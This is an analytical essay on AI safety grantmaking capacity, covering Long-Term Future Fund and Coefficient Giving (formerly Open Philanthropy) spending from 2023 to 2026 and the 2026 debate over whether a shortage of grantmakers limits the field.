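The two shortages also made each other worse. With less money, the fund had to raise its bar for grants, and managers deliberated longer over borderline cases. They held some promising applications in the hope that donations would arrive and tried to pass others to different funders, which added to the delays. Staff also had little time for donors because they spent so much of it on applications. Parikh estimated that EA Funds had spent roughly 100 times as long evaluating and comparing grants as raising money.

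By mid-September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Donors had used up the match by late December. One manager in the discussion Zhang hosted said staff time had historically been the tighter limit and could easily become so again after the fundraising.

The gap of $640,000 a month came to $7.7 million a year, about 1 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave to all causes in 2023, so Open Philanthropy could have afforded to fill it. Money was the immediate limit for the Long-Term Future Fund even though the field's largest donor still had plenty.

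Open Philanthropy would have found it harder to examine the projects directly. A fund manager who also worked there said Ajeya Cotra was the only person working full-time on its technical AI safety grants, and warned against assuming that a project was weak because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it. Only around 10 percent of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy.

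A larger grant to the fund would have avoided this problem but defeated the purpose of separating the two organizations. Open Philanthropy may also have doubted that the fund's next grants were good enough. Claire Zabel, who supervised Bergal there, wrote in the August update that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement, and that the money would otherwise probably have gone to other grantmaking projects.

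### Open Philanthropy's losses and its hiring drive

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, as Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). By early 2024 they had recovered about half of the loss. Open Philanthropy also paused new commitments for work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety, until early 2023.

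The Future Fund's disappearance strengthened the case for spending in one respect. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars, and without it, expected future funding to reduce catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that returns to grantmaking are logarithmic, which means the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending and doubles if expected spending halves.

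Open Philanthropy raised its bar for catastrophic-risk grants after FTX's collapse and decided to keep it there. It still planned to roughly double this spending over the next few years if it could find enough good projects. Berger estimated that the supply of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50 percent a year, with early signs of a slowdown. At that rate the supply would double in less than two years, so a shortage of projects seemed unlikely to stop the plan.

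Berger was more worried about staff. Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grantmaking had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but its program staff had only doubled. He concluded that the organization had hired too slowly and could not pursue all the opportunities that arose as concern about AI spread.

By the same figures, however, giving per staff member rose about 3.5 times in three years. The small staff may have missed good projects, but it did not stop total giving from growing quickly. A lower bar for grants probably helped. Open Philanthropy had supported the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when FTX's money made funds seem abundant. It later asked for the building to be sold because the venue no longer met the bar. Berger regretted the damage to effective altruism's reputation, but he didn't think a grant was a mistake just because it looked worse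 after expected funding fell by half. He argued that a funder with no such grants had been spending too cautiously.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy expanded its work on catastrophic risks more by hiring than by making extra grants. Berger expected one large recruiting round to bring in 10 to 15 people. In March 2025 he wrote that the whole organization had grown from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024.

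The larger staff does not seem to have increased total giving in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave more than $750 million in 2023. Coefficient Giving reported over $1 billion for 2025, up more than 50 percent from 2024, which implies roughly $670 million for 2024 if both round figures are close to the exact ones. The comparison is rough because two record grants for global health, totaling $129 million, raised the 2023 figure. Some of the new employees worked in communications, operations or donor relations. Several teams had interim leaders during 2024, and new grantmakers need time before they recommend much money.

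### Why technical AI spending stayed low

Berger judged in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to spend on technical AI safety, to which it had committed about $50 million in 2024. He blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with earlier technical grants. The organization had also been slow to see how progress in AI was making technical research more useful.

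Open Philanthropy thought it saw too few good projects, a view it later judged partly mistaken. Hiring more grantmakers would not have changed that view if they had shared it. A senior specialist, however, might have corrected the mistake sooner, for instance by noticing that researchers could now use language models to test some predictions that had been purely theoretical. The hiring problem and the pessimism about projects are therefore hard to separate.

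Open Philanthropy looked for such a specialist outside the organization but did not find one. Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI capabilities and planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years. Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio late that year and began building a team.

About half of the 2024 money, roughly $25 million, went to better tests of what AI agents can do. Open Philanthropy had published a request for proposals on this subject in 2023. The rest went to all other technical work, including research on making AI systems safer.

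Berger also thought the organization had probably been too slow to hire staff for AI information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. It had recognized the subject's importance early, but in recent years nobody on the staff had clearly been responsible for it. A shortage like this doesn't necessarily create a backlog of proposals, because people with good ideas may not apply to a funder that shows little interest in their subject. The funder may then mistake the lack of proposals for a lack of worthwhile projects.

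Timelines had shortened, but Berger described it as an open question whether Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to give significantly faster, and said the answer depended partly on whether grantees could use the money quickly and well. The technical team was already advertising a request for proposals for at least $40 million, most of a year's spending at the 2024 rate.

### The technical team triples

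In late 2025 one of the team's three grant investigators wrote a public appeal for applicants. The investigator reported that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, while the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. The team therefore believed it was funding about three times as many excellent projects as before, and about three times as many marginal ones. Coefficient Giving later put its technical AI safety giving at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total apparently covered more than 200 grants.

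This is the best available natural experiment on whether staffing limits AI safety funding, because the organization, main donor and subject stayed the same from year to year. The figures give a rough idea of how much each investigator handled.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety giving | $46 million | $157 million |
| Investigators | about 1 | 3 |
| Money per investigator | about $46 million | about $52 million |
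| Grants per investigator | unknown | at least 67 |
| Average grant | unknown | at most $785,000 |

The estimate of one investigator in 2024 comes from dividing the later headcount by three, but the team that tripled may have included people who did not investigate grants. The 2025 figure is a count at a single date. If the team averaged two investigators that year because of hires partway through, each handled about $79 million and at least 100 grants. Staff would then have doubled while money per investigator rose by about 70 percent, so extra people would account for only part of the growth. Some of the 2025 grants probably began as investigations in 2024, and managers and support staff did part of the work.

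Even 67 grants a year is more than one a week. If each investigation lasted two months, an investigator would have had about 11 under way at any time. The Long-Term Future Fund completed more, about 175 grants per full-time worker, but its average grant was less than a twentieth as large, and it moved about $6 million per worker.

The investigator who wrote the appeal spent most of the working week trying to get better proposals, partly by steering applicants toward bigger plans. For example, Jason Gross, a researcher, asked for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, he and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million for a more ambitious project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. They founded a startup, Theorem, and said they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

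The appeal cited this one success to attract applicants. Theorem later raised money at a high valuation, which is evidence of commercial promise but not of an effect on AI safety. Still, the grant was 100 times the original request because a grantmaker had time to discuss it. Staff time can limit the size of grants as well as their number.

### What the published totals cover

Coefficient's figures for AI safety in 2025 range from $140 million to more than $400 million, mostly because they cover different parts of its work.

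| Source | 2024 | 2025 | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator's appeal, late 2025 | $40 million | over $140 million | The technical team's grants, with 2025 unfinished |
| Berger, March 2025 | about $50 million | – | Technical AI safety research |
| Coefficient Giving, March 2026 | $46 million | $157 million | All technical AI safety giving |
| Coefficient Giving, September 2026 | $168 million | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
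| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | – | over $400 million | AI safety as a whole |

Rounding, or totals taken before the year ended, could explain the small differences among the technical totals. Some sources also describe grants "made" and others money "committed," which may be dated differently.

Subtracting technical giving from the September 2026 totals leaves $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025 for security and fieldbuilding, which includes training programs and other efforts to bring people into the field. The description of those totals doesn't mention governance or policy. Grants for that work may explain why 80,000 Hours gives a figure at least $50 million higher, but neither source breaks down the difference.

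Coefficient shared the 80,000 Hours figure privately, and it was not public as of August 2026. Manifund's total for published grants is very close to that figure, but Manifund counted 232 grants. If the technical team made more than 200, only about 30 would be left for all the other AI teams, so the published list probably omits or combines many small grants. Berger also noted that Open Philanthropy's database generally left out grants funded by donors other than Good Ventures.

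### How much of the growth came from staff

As the technical team grew, it published a detailed RFP on several research directions, and Coefficient changed its approval process for grants under that RFP so the team could move faster. During the same period, more capable AI systems made useful experiments easier to design, and many people came to expect transformative AI sooner.

People at Coefficient have emphasized different causes. The investigator's appeal linked the extra grants to the extra staff. Coefficient Giving wrote that in early 2025 a lack of useful research directions had stopped being the main obstacle, leaving funding and talent as the limits. It also wrote that the RFP had helped to more than triple spending. Both accounts could be right, since somebody has to read the proposals an RFP brings in. One grantmaker working alone might have received just as many good proposals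 and left most of them waiting.

The decision to spend more may also have caused the hiring. By March 2025 Berger thought technical spending had been too low and described the organization as playing catch-up. Having decided to spend more, Open Philanthropy could perhaps have done so without new investigators by making larger grants to organizations it already knew, since its giving per staff member had grown quickly between 2019 and 2022. Such grants would probably have reached fewer new people and subjects.

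Coefficient's other teams offer a rough comparison. Its technical giving grew by 241 percent from 2024 to 2025, while its funding for security and fieldbuilding grew by 59 percent. These teams had the same main donor and saw the same progress in AI, so a general belief in shorter timelines is unlikely to explain the whole difference. An RFP alone isn't enough to explain it either, because the fieldbuilding team had opened two in 2024. New staff, faster approval and more promising technical research remain likely causes, but their effects can't be separated without staff numbers for the other teams.

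The timing also suggests that shorter timelines played a limited role in the growth of 2025. Coefficient was already preparing for the possibility of shorter timelines early that year, but Berger wrote in March 2026 that its leaders had been paying closer attention to it "in recent months." By those months, the technical team had already made most or all of its 2025 grants.

The claim that quality held steady is harder to check. The team judged its own grants, and most of the projects it funded in 2025 could not have produced much by the time the investigator wrote. Extra money usually goes to somewhat weaker projects, as in the NIH's 2009 stimulus grants, so it would be surprising if the spread of quality stayed the same after a tripling.

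A colleague of the investigator offered a plausible explanation. The investigator knew more than the rest of the team about theoretical research and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and had opened up grantmaking in both. A team that starts on a neglected subject can fund the best projects first. The colleague thought there were probably more subjects of similar size that nobody at Coefficient had time to explore. If this is right, new specialists should maintain the average quality of grants for as long as such subjects remain, while generalists working through the same pool of proposals would soon reach weaker ones.

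An outside critic who had spoken with Coefficient three times doubted that its technical grants were well chosen. The critic thought most of its grantmakers did not deeply understand the hardest problems in AI safety, and so seldom funded the work that experienced researchers on those problems considered most useful. If so, steady quality would mean that the team had tripled its spending without correcting this neglect. But the critic also guessed that one grantmaker with the right understanding could double the amount of very well-directed money, a stronger claim for the value of a single hire than the team's own.

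In a fairer test, outside specialists would rate random samples of the 2024 and 2025 grants a few years later, without knowing which year each grant was from. The specialists would need to represent both sides of this disagreement, or the choice of specialists could decide the result. The team wanted to hire three or four more investigators for 2026 but doubted it would find enough who met its standards.

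## Early 2026: the dispute over a shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient soon wanted far more than three or four new investigators. In spring 2026 it advertised at least ten jobs for grantmakers and senior generalists, on five teams working on AI and biosecurity. It wrote in the announcement that its biggest bottleneck was "people, not funding" and that it had more promising opportunities than it could evaluate.

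Hazell and Muehlhauser argued this at greater length. Hazell published his essay in March, a few weeks after leaving Coefficient's AI governance team. Muehlhauser, whose team was hiring, published *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in May. Both knew the work well and were urging readers to apply for jobs. The most useful replies came from readers who doubted their argument.

### Counting the grantmakers

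Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time workers worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. With program leaders, advisers and people in related jobs included, the number rose to perhaps 70 to 90. According to an estimate from late 2026, Coefficient alone had about 75 full-time workers, including some support staff, so either the field had grown quickly by then or the wider count was too low.

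Hazell expected these 30 to 60 grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. A total of $1 billion would average $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker. This high average doesn't prove a shortage, since a few large renewals could account for most of the money.

Hazell calculated from archived staff lists that Coefficient's program staff for catastrophic risks had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26 to 36 percent a year. Coefficient planned to more than double its AI giving in 2026 alone. Each grantmaker would have to distribute far more money unless Coefficient hired much faster than before.

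Besides the backlog of plausible proposals he had seen at Coefficient, Hazell described ideas for new projects that came up regularly but that the team never explored. He wrote that even a week of looking into a neglected subject could turn up exciting opportunities, because few people had examined many of the subjects on the team's list.

The governance team closed its RFP so that staff could do more active grantmaking. This is better evidence of a grantmaker shortage than a recruiter's complaint, because the team gave up something it valued. Muehlhauser wrote that he would have preferred to do both. But he also wrote that many critical gaps remained for which the team had received no good applications, so the team may have closed the RFP partly because it wasn't attracting the right applications.

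Muehlhauser claimed that a new AI grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, and that with one fewer hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient gave a lower figure in its announcement, an average of at least $10 million a year per grantmaker, but added that many moved more than $50 million in their first year. The average covered all five teams, including biosecurity, which may explain some of the difference.

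A grantmaker can move much more money than would have gone unspent without them. If colleagues would have made two-thirds of a new hire's $30 million in grants anyway, the hire adds $10 million. Muehlhauser thought colleagues would grant little of that money themselves. But he also expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into strategy and active grantmaking, which take far more hours per dollar than renewals. A new hire doing mostly that work could reach $30 million only by making large first grants to new organizations or by also handling some big renewals.

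The money would also still arrive, but later. Muehlhauser thought a year's delay would be very harmful, because many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to take over AI research completely within a year or two.

Part of the argument concerned future money. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Several funders told 80,000 Hours that they worried about finding enough people to manage the increase. Its guide argues that the field would need dozens of new grantmakers even if annual giving only doubled. Hazell added that donors give more readily when skilled people are available to find and check projects, so a shortage of grantmakers could also reduce donations.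 This is plausible, but he gave no example of a donor who had held back for that reason.

### Why funders hire slowly

Funders look for people who already know the field. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to have at least a basic understanding of AI safety and ideally professional experience in it. It quotes Ollie Rodriguez, formerly of Longview, as saying that grantmaking is "more like a skill than a path," meaning that people usually develop it in other jobs first.

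However, Coefficient has done well with people who had little experience. Muehlhauser named four grantmakers, including Hazell, whom his team had hired during or soon after their studies. Within 18 months, all four had moved a great deal of money and helped set the team's strategy. Hazell recalls taking the job partly because it was the only one in AI safety open to him and he was running out of savings. Muehlhauser chose these successes from his own team's hires, and a commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Still, their success shows that not every role requires several years of work in AI safety.

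Judgment about people is harder to teach or test. Hazell wrote that many of the bright, committed applicants he had seen lacked several traits he considered important, such as spotting gaps in the field and telling whether a particular team could carry out its plan. A manager can read a researcher's draft before publication, but checking whether a grantmaker was right to trust a founder may require repeating much of the investigation, which makes funders slow to give new staff authority. Bergal described the same problem from her own work at the Long-Term Future Fund, where she spent more time on an application if its evaluator was new.

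New staff need experienced managers, who are scarce. Muehlhauser wrote that his team could hire only so many early-career people before it needed another manager. Hazell thought the tightest shortage was of people with perhaps six or more years of work experience who could manage others, set strategy and build a team. This explanation goes back further than the others, since Karnofsky blamed a lack of management capacity as early as 2016.

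Coefficient was already trying to hire more managers when a reader suggested it. In July it recruited Caleb Watney to oversee its work on American AI policy, among other things, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney had co-founded and jointly led the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient had supported from early on. Because he came from a grantee, how much the field lost by the move depends on how well the institute could replace him.

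Researchers have their own reasons to stay in their current jobs. Kim observes that people who can see what the field lacks often already hold influential jobs and rarely want to leave them. Hazell lists drawbacks of grantmaking, including that it leaves little time to spend six months on one question and produces no paper for peers to read. 80,000 Hours adds that the experience may have little value outside AI safety. The main evidence that these concerns deter people is Hazell's impression from running hiring rounds and encouraging many people to apply. Muehlhauser mentioned that strong candidates sometimes turned down offers, but he did not say how many did or why.

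The evidence that pay is an obstacle is weaker. Neither Hazell nor Muehlhauser blamed it. But Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for top talent, and a researcher qualified to judge technical grants could presumably get the same offers from AI companies. If low pay were the main problem, more finalists should accept when offered a higher salary, and a funder could test this in a single hiring round.

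Finally, Coefficient keeps its standards for staff high. Robi Rahman, a forum user, asked why it didn't offer the job to the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it did not hire anyone below its bar for overall fit and so often ended a hiring round with too few people. He said managers' limited time was one of several reasons for this, but did not name the others. An anonymous commenter doubted that managers' time could justify leaving millions of dollars unspent.

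Muehlhauser also acknowledged that Coefficient could judge applicants only so well because both sides had limited time for the process. It therefore probably rejects some people who are above the bar. An employer can have too few staff even when it has many applicants and has turned away several good grantmakers.

### Five organizations and $50 million

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, objected to Muehlhauser's post. He said five organizations could each use an extra $10 million in ways Coefficient itself should consider worthwhile, and offhand he named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He asked why Coefficient hadn't sent them the money if it was sitting in an account for lack of grantmakers.

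He also pointed to SFF, which had sometimes hired him as a temporary evaluator. These evaluators know the community but may not have years of AI safety experience. They investigate for a month or two, then direct millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that this method is either easy and effective, in which case Coefficient could copy it, or so difficult that SFF is doing harm and should stop.

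Another commenter noted that nearly all of the five organizations already had money from Coefficient, and that most had received it in the past year, though perhaps less than Alexander had in mind. Muehlhauser would not discuss individual groups, but gave four general reasons why good grantees have funding gaps. More grantmakers would help with only two of them, the queue for renewals and the lack of time to check whether recently funded grantees could use more money. He added that Alexander might not have heard about a large grant that Coefficient had just approved.

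A reader can't tell how much of the $50 million was waiting for a grantmaker unless they know which reason applied to each organization. One commenter suggested that Coefficient share this information with SFF, which would also help the evaluators there. An organization in Coefficient's queue may need only a few months of support, while SFF's evaluators might want to look more closely at one that Coefficient had judged to be below its bar.

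Muehlhauser was not familiar with many of the grantees in SFF's latest round. Many others were existing Coefficient grantees that he was happy to fund generously. He knew something about some grantees that made him less optimistic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have funded them.

This suggests that part-time evaluators may choose well enough to do a lot of good and still make some grants that a better-informed funder would refuse, a possibility that Alexander's dilemma leaves out. If so, Coefficient could copy SFF for part of its budget and accept the extra mistakes, especially with organizations it already knows.

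Muehlhauser's main answer was that his new staff would spend most of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. As far as he knew, SFF's evaluators did almost none of this and mostly responded to applications. This is a good reason to want more staff, because a month of part-time reading won't produce founders for new organizations. It is a weaker reason to leave money idle in the meantime, because a funder can support strong existing groups with relatively little labor while it looks for founders. The exception is a funder that thinks those groups have no more room for funding above its bar, in which case at least some of the money is unspent because of the bar.

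### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's regrantors, questioned whether the field had too few grantmakers. Extending older estimates of the field's growth, he put the number of full-time AI safety workers at about 1,400. He assumed there were 50 grantmakers, a number in the upper half of Hazell's range, which gave 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organization has ten employees, a figure he got from the AI model Claude, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organizations. Many of the 1,400 didn't need grants because they worked for AI companies or governments.

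A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that a better ratio would count the people who could work in AI safety if funded, since active grantmaking brings new people into the field. The grantmaker also defended the time spent on renewals, citing a colleague who had worked closely with Heron AI Security on its new programs and on a list of pressing problems in information security.

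Abramovitch was unconvinced. He pointed out that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, some grantmakers should do something else. He was also wary of counting everyone who might join the field, because that could include almost all of humanity.

Abramovitch's ratio of AI safety workers to grantmakers depends heavily on the estimates behind it. With 30 grantmakers, it would be 47 to one, and with 90 it would be 16 to one. The ratio is also a poor measure of workload, because a grant to one researcher can take nearly as much checking as a grant that pays for ten. Coefficient's technical team made at least 67 grants per investigator in 2025, whereas Abramovitch's figures imply three organizations per grantmaker. Some of the team's grants went to individuals, academics or newcomers, whom a count of established AI safety workers may miss.

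Another commenter compared the field with space technology, where an application may run to 75 pages, and with public subsidy programs that fund fewer than 5 percent of applicants. To this commenter, AI safety seemed by comparison to have few grantmakers for its number of workers. Such comparisons are rough because funders work in different ways. When Manifund's founder calculated a ratio of 20 to 1 in a comment on Hazell's essay, Hazell thought the right number depended on the field's maturity, its supply of ideas and money, and how well AI systems could do the work. The number of workers also depended partly on how many grantmakers there were to fund them.

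Abramovitch's point about what grantmakers could otherwise do is harder to dismiss. He speculated that the average grantmaker was more talented than the average grantee. If so, each new grantmaker might have made a very good researcher or founder. Hazell asked readers to compare what they could achieve in a year as a researcher with what they could make happen with $10 million to $30 million and time to find people. He told them to discount the result for grants that others would have made anyway. But unless they also share the remaining credit with the donor and the people who do the work, the comparison will favor grantmaking almost automatically.

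### More than 1,500 applicants

In his May post, Muehlhauser said that Coefficient had extended its deadline to May 24 because it had too few applications. In late June an anonymous forum user replied by posting a rejection email for the same jobs. According to the email, Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them. If it filled ten jobs, fewer than one applicant in 100 would have succeeded.

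The person who posted the email considered the bottleneck imaginary. Another anonymous commenter had already suggested, without evidence, that Coefficient wanted more applicants to make its acceptance rate look impressive. More likely, many people applied late, or Coefficient had plenty of applications in May but not enough strong ones. The same commenter conceded that most applications for such jobs were probably AI-written and came from people who knew nothing about the field, but still guessed that each job must attract at least ten qualified candidates.

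The number of applications shows that many people want to be grantmakers, but it is much weaker evidence of how many could do the job well. As with grants, inviting a wide range of people to apply lowers the acceptance rate whatever the standard, and Coefficient's announcement encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified.

That encouragement takes up both staff and applicants' time. Spending 15 minutes on each of 1,500 applications would take staff 375 hours, or more than nine weeks of one person's full-time work, before they interviewed anyone. Alexander wrote that he no longer urged suitable friends to apply for such jobs, because organizations often asked desperately for people and then rejected thousands of very capable ones. If others do the same, a funder that exaggerates how open its jobs are may lose the candidates it wants.

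According to the email, candidates had also stood out by having meaningful experience in AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, and by proposing important, neglected and feasible projects. In a short assignment, they had reasoned well about uncertainty and written in the clear, dense, analytical style that Coefficient uses for grant investigations. These criteria are sensible, but the one about style favors people who already know Coefficient's habits. The 80,000 Hours guide, whose author used to write for Coefficient, advises applicants to read Coefficient's blog partly because it will make them stronger candidates. An experienced grantmaker from a traditional foundation might do poorly on the assignment and still be able to learn the style in a few weeks.

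### Checking less, or hiring below the bar

Several readers thought Coefficient could ease the shortage by changing its own standards. One, who had done some work at a startup incubator, had the impression that its grantmakers spent a lot of time forming detailed views of each grant, and asked why it didn't make investigations less rigorous before hiring more people. The reader guessed that Coefficient would point to the value of active grantmaking, but was skeptical of that too. They argued that it is hard to pass on a vision for a project, and hard to find someone capable who isn't already doing something equally good, so people often achieve more by founding one project themselves than by persuading others to found two.

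In June Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders had already become less demanding about investigations than they were a year earlier. Coefficient had indeed begun simplifying its approvals that spring. It was therefore treating the amount of checking as adjustable while describing staff as the main limit.

Others suggested leaving hiring rounds open longer or accepting slightly weaker candidates. Whether that would help depends mostly on how much supervision those candidates need. For example, a manager who can move $50 million in grants a year would move $10 million less if supervising a new hire took a fifth of their time. If the new hire moves $30 million but does only half as much good per dollar, those grants are worth $15 million of the manager's, and the funder comes out ahead. If supervision takes two-fifths of the manager's time, the loss rises to $20 million,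 and the funder would have done better to leave the job empty.

The example makes hiring look better than it is by treating unspent money as worthless, though the funder could still grant it a year later, and by leaving out harmful grants. But it also counts only the first year, when a new hire needs the most help, which understates the value of hiring. On these numbers, Muehlhauser's argument about managers' time is a reasonable defense of the hiring bar only if weaker hires need a great deal of supervision or tend to leave early. Both happened at the Long-Term Future Fund, but its managers were mostly part-time volunteers or employees of other organizations, so full-time staff at Coefficient might do better.

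### What kind of shortage it was

Aaron Scher, another commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, was puzzled by what funders meant by a shortage of grantmakers, since nearly every organization believes it needs more staff. He distinguished four situations by whether strong applicants and money were plentiful or scarce, and thought AI safety had a lot of money and few strong applicants. In that case, he reasoned, more people to read applications would achieve little, and the value of new grantmakers would depend on whether active grantmaking worked. He had not seen evidence that justified much confidence that it did.

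Hazell's backlog and Alexander's five organizations suggest instead that the field has plenty of money and good projects. Scher thought a funder in that position could manage with its existing staff by setting a fairly low bar, though it might still want more people to catch harmful projects. One person who replied noted that donors often restrict what a funder may support, and argued that a lower bar would add legal and administrative work, which grows with the number of grants, however small.

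Coefficient's supporters have described two different problems. Hazell wrote that good proposals were waiting for attention, and Muehlhauser wrote that important gaps had attracted no good proposals. Both can be true, since one subject may have a long queue while another has no applicants. But the first problem requires people who can judge proposals quickly, and the second requires people who can design a project and persuade a founder to run it. The word "grantmaker" covers both jobs, which makes the shortage sound more uniform than it probably was.

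The word "shortage" is also ambiguous when applied to the labor market. A funder's own hiring records could help separate the possible meanings.

| What is scarce | What the records would show |
| --- | --- |
| Able people | Few applicants reach the final stage, and those who narrowly miss the bar do poorly when they make grants elsewhere |
| Willing people | Many finalists decline, citing pay or a wish to stay in research |
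| Managers | Teams turn away finalists who met the bar, and hire faster once a manager joins |
| Nothing except tolerance for weaker hires | People who narrowly miss the bar do about as well as people who narrowly clear it |

For the last comparison, a funder could follow rejected finalists who later became regrantors or joined another funder, and have outside specialists rate their grants alongside those of its own new staff. This would resemble the study of NIH projects that had narrowly missed regular funding. The groups would be small and their budgets would differ, but even a rough result would be more useful than another count of applicants.

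The public evidence best supports the view that the shortage came from having too few managers and a deliberately high hiring bar. Muehlhauser admitted to both, and his early-career hires suggest that capable beginners are available if someone has time to train them. The evidence gives less support to the view that hardly anyone could do the job. Senior people who understand AI safety, judge others well and want to give up other work may be rare, but it is impossible to say how rare without figures for job offers and refusals.

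By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year. It said it was still hiring aggressively and still short of staff time, but did not say how many people it had hired from the spring round or how many finalists had declined. Those figures, and the number of good proposals in its queue, would help show how much the staff shortage was limiting its grantmaking. If a second team investigated a random sample of the proposals that had waited longest, the share it approved would show how much worthwhile spending the shortage was delaying.

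### Training and finding grantmakers

By August 2026, 80,000 Hours had heard of only a few opportunities to train in grantmaking. Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, runs a program on grantmaking and on advising wealthy donors. The Astra Fellowship, run by the AI safety center Constellation, has included strategy and governance projects linked to grantmaking. Hazell considers Astra a good way to test whether the work suits someone. He also wrote that Coefficient had little trouble attracting bright young applicants. Fellowships for beginners may therefore add to an already large group unless they produce people who need less management.

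Kim was preparing a course on the fundamentals of AI safety grantmaking for BlueDot. In May she was asking grantmakers to help write it or act as mentors, and one reader with decades of experience making and administering grants offered to help. In July she was still recruiting grantmakers for the curriculum. The course was supposed to relieve the shortage of grantmakers, but it depended on grantmakers who were already busy, at least until it had graduates who could teach others.

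Experienced grantmakers from other fields could be useful sooner than beginners. 80,000 Hours thinks someone from a major foundation could be a strong candidate after learning the basics of AI safety, even without a formal background in it. They would already know how to read a budget, check references and turn people down, and a senior recruit might also be able to manage beginners. Moves between AI safety funders, such as Hazell's from Coefficient to Astralis, don't add grantmakers to the field.

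Peter Slattery, who had discussed the problem with Coefficient staff, suggested headhunting people with strong forecasting records. He also proposed starting people on very small grants or part-time work and giving larger budgets to those who did well. Coefficient could direct applicants who narrowly missed its bar to these early roles. Good candidates who won't risk a long application for a job they may not like could try the work first, and funders could judge them on real decisions instead of a test assignment. BlueDot's small grants would suit this because they average about $7,200, which limits the loss from a mistake. But someone who is good at awarding travel money may not be good at finding a person to found a large institute.

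Part-time reviewers are the most widely used remedy so far. SFF and Manifund rely on them, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's post noted that paying outside reviewers is standard in other fields. Independent reviewers are harder to find in AI safety, because the people who know a subject best often work with the applicants or compete with them. The founders of grantmaking.ai hoped that public reviews would reveal new talent. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, they also raised the idea of a formal group of trainees who would learn to evaluate grants while building a record on the site, but the group did not yet exist in April.

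Kim would divide up the work so that each grantmaker needs fewer skills. The Institute for Progress, where Watney used to work, pays $10,000 for project proposals it publishes and $1,000 for ideas, and doesn't expect the writers to run the projects. It develops the plans, presents them to donors and helps look for someone to lead each project. Another organization, Atlas Computing, wants to employ people full-time to find and define neglected problems. Funders would then only have to decide whether someone could carry out a finished plan. That is still hard to judge, as one reader of her post objected, and founders may care less about a plan somebody else wrote. But dividing the work would let people with good ideas contribute without leaving their jobs.

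Vacancies matter less if each grantmaker can do more, and Coefficient has assigned one employee, Webster, to increase its staff's use of AI. In *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, Webster (2026) describes a full-time job, then only a few months old, in which he trains colleagues, introduces new tools and builds AI into their routines. The founders of grantmaking.ai expected that within a year or two AI agents would do much of the gathering and sorting of information about grants, and help evaluate it. They imagined software that would sort applications and warn funders when an organization was running out of money.

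These tools will probably help most with passive grantmaking, where staff read and write long documents. Deciding whether to trust a founder, or persuading a researcher to leave a good job, still depends on conversations and reputation. When Coefficient Giving listed the changes that had sped up its grantmaking by September, it credited simpler approvals and shorter investigations and did not mention AI tools.

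## Mid-2026: shorter investigations and larger grants

The simpler approvals and shorter investigations coincided with a sharp rise in Coefficient Giving's AI spending. In the annual letter published in March 2026, Berger, its chief executive, warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. But in September, Coefficient announced that it had committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

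### The March forecast

Berger based his warning on a shortage of staff time. Coefficient's grantmakers had to divide their time between giving existing grantees more money and helping create new organizations that could take large sums later. He thought new organizations often produced better results in the end, though they took more work. If several teams concentrated on them, AI spending might rise little in 2026 and then grow in 2027 and 2028. He still hoped for a large increase, so he was cautioning about priorities more than predicting flat spending.

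Two months later, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser gave a much higher estimate of around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient advised. By September, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion.

Muehlhauser's figure covers one donor's money for all AI work, while the September figure covers only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding and apparently includes every donor. The September figure is the latest public total, though it is partly a projection. If the projection is correct, Coefficient's commitments to these fields will be at least 2.8 times the $351 million of 2025.

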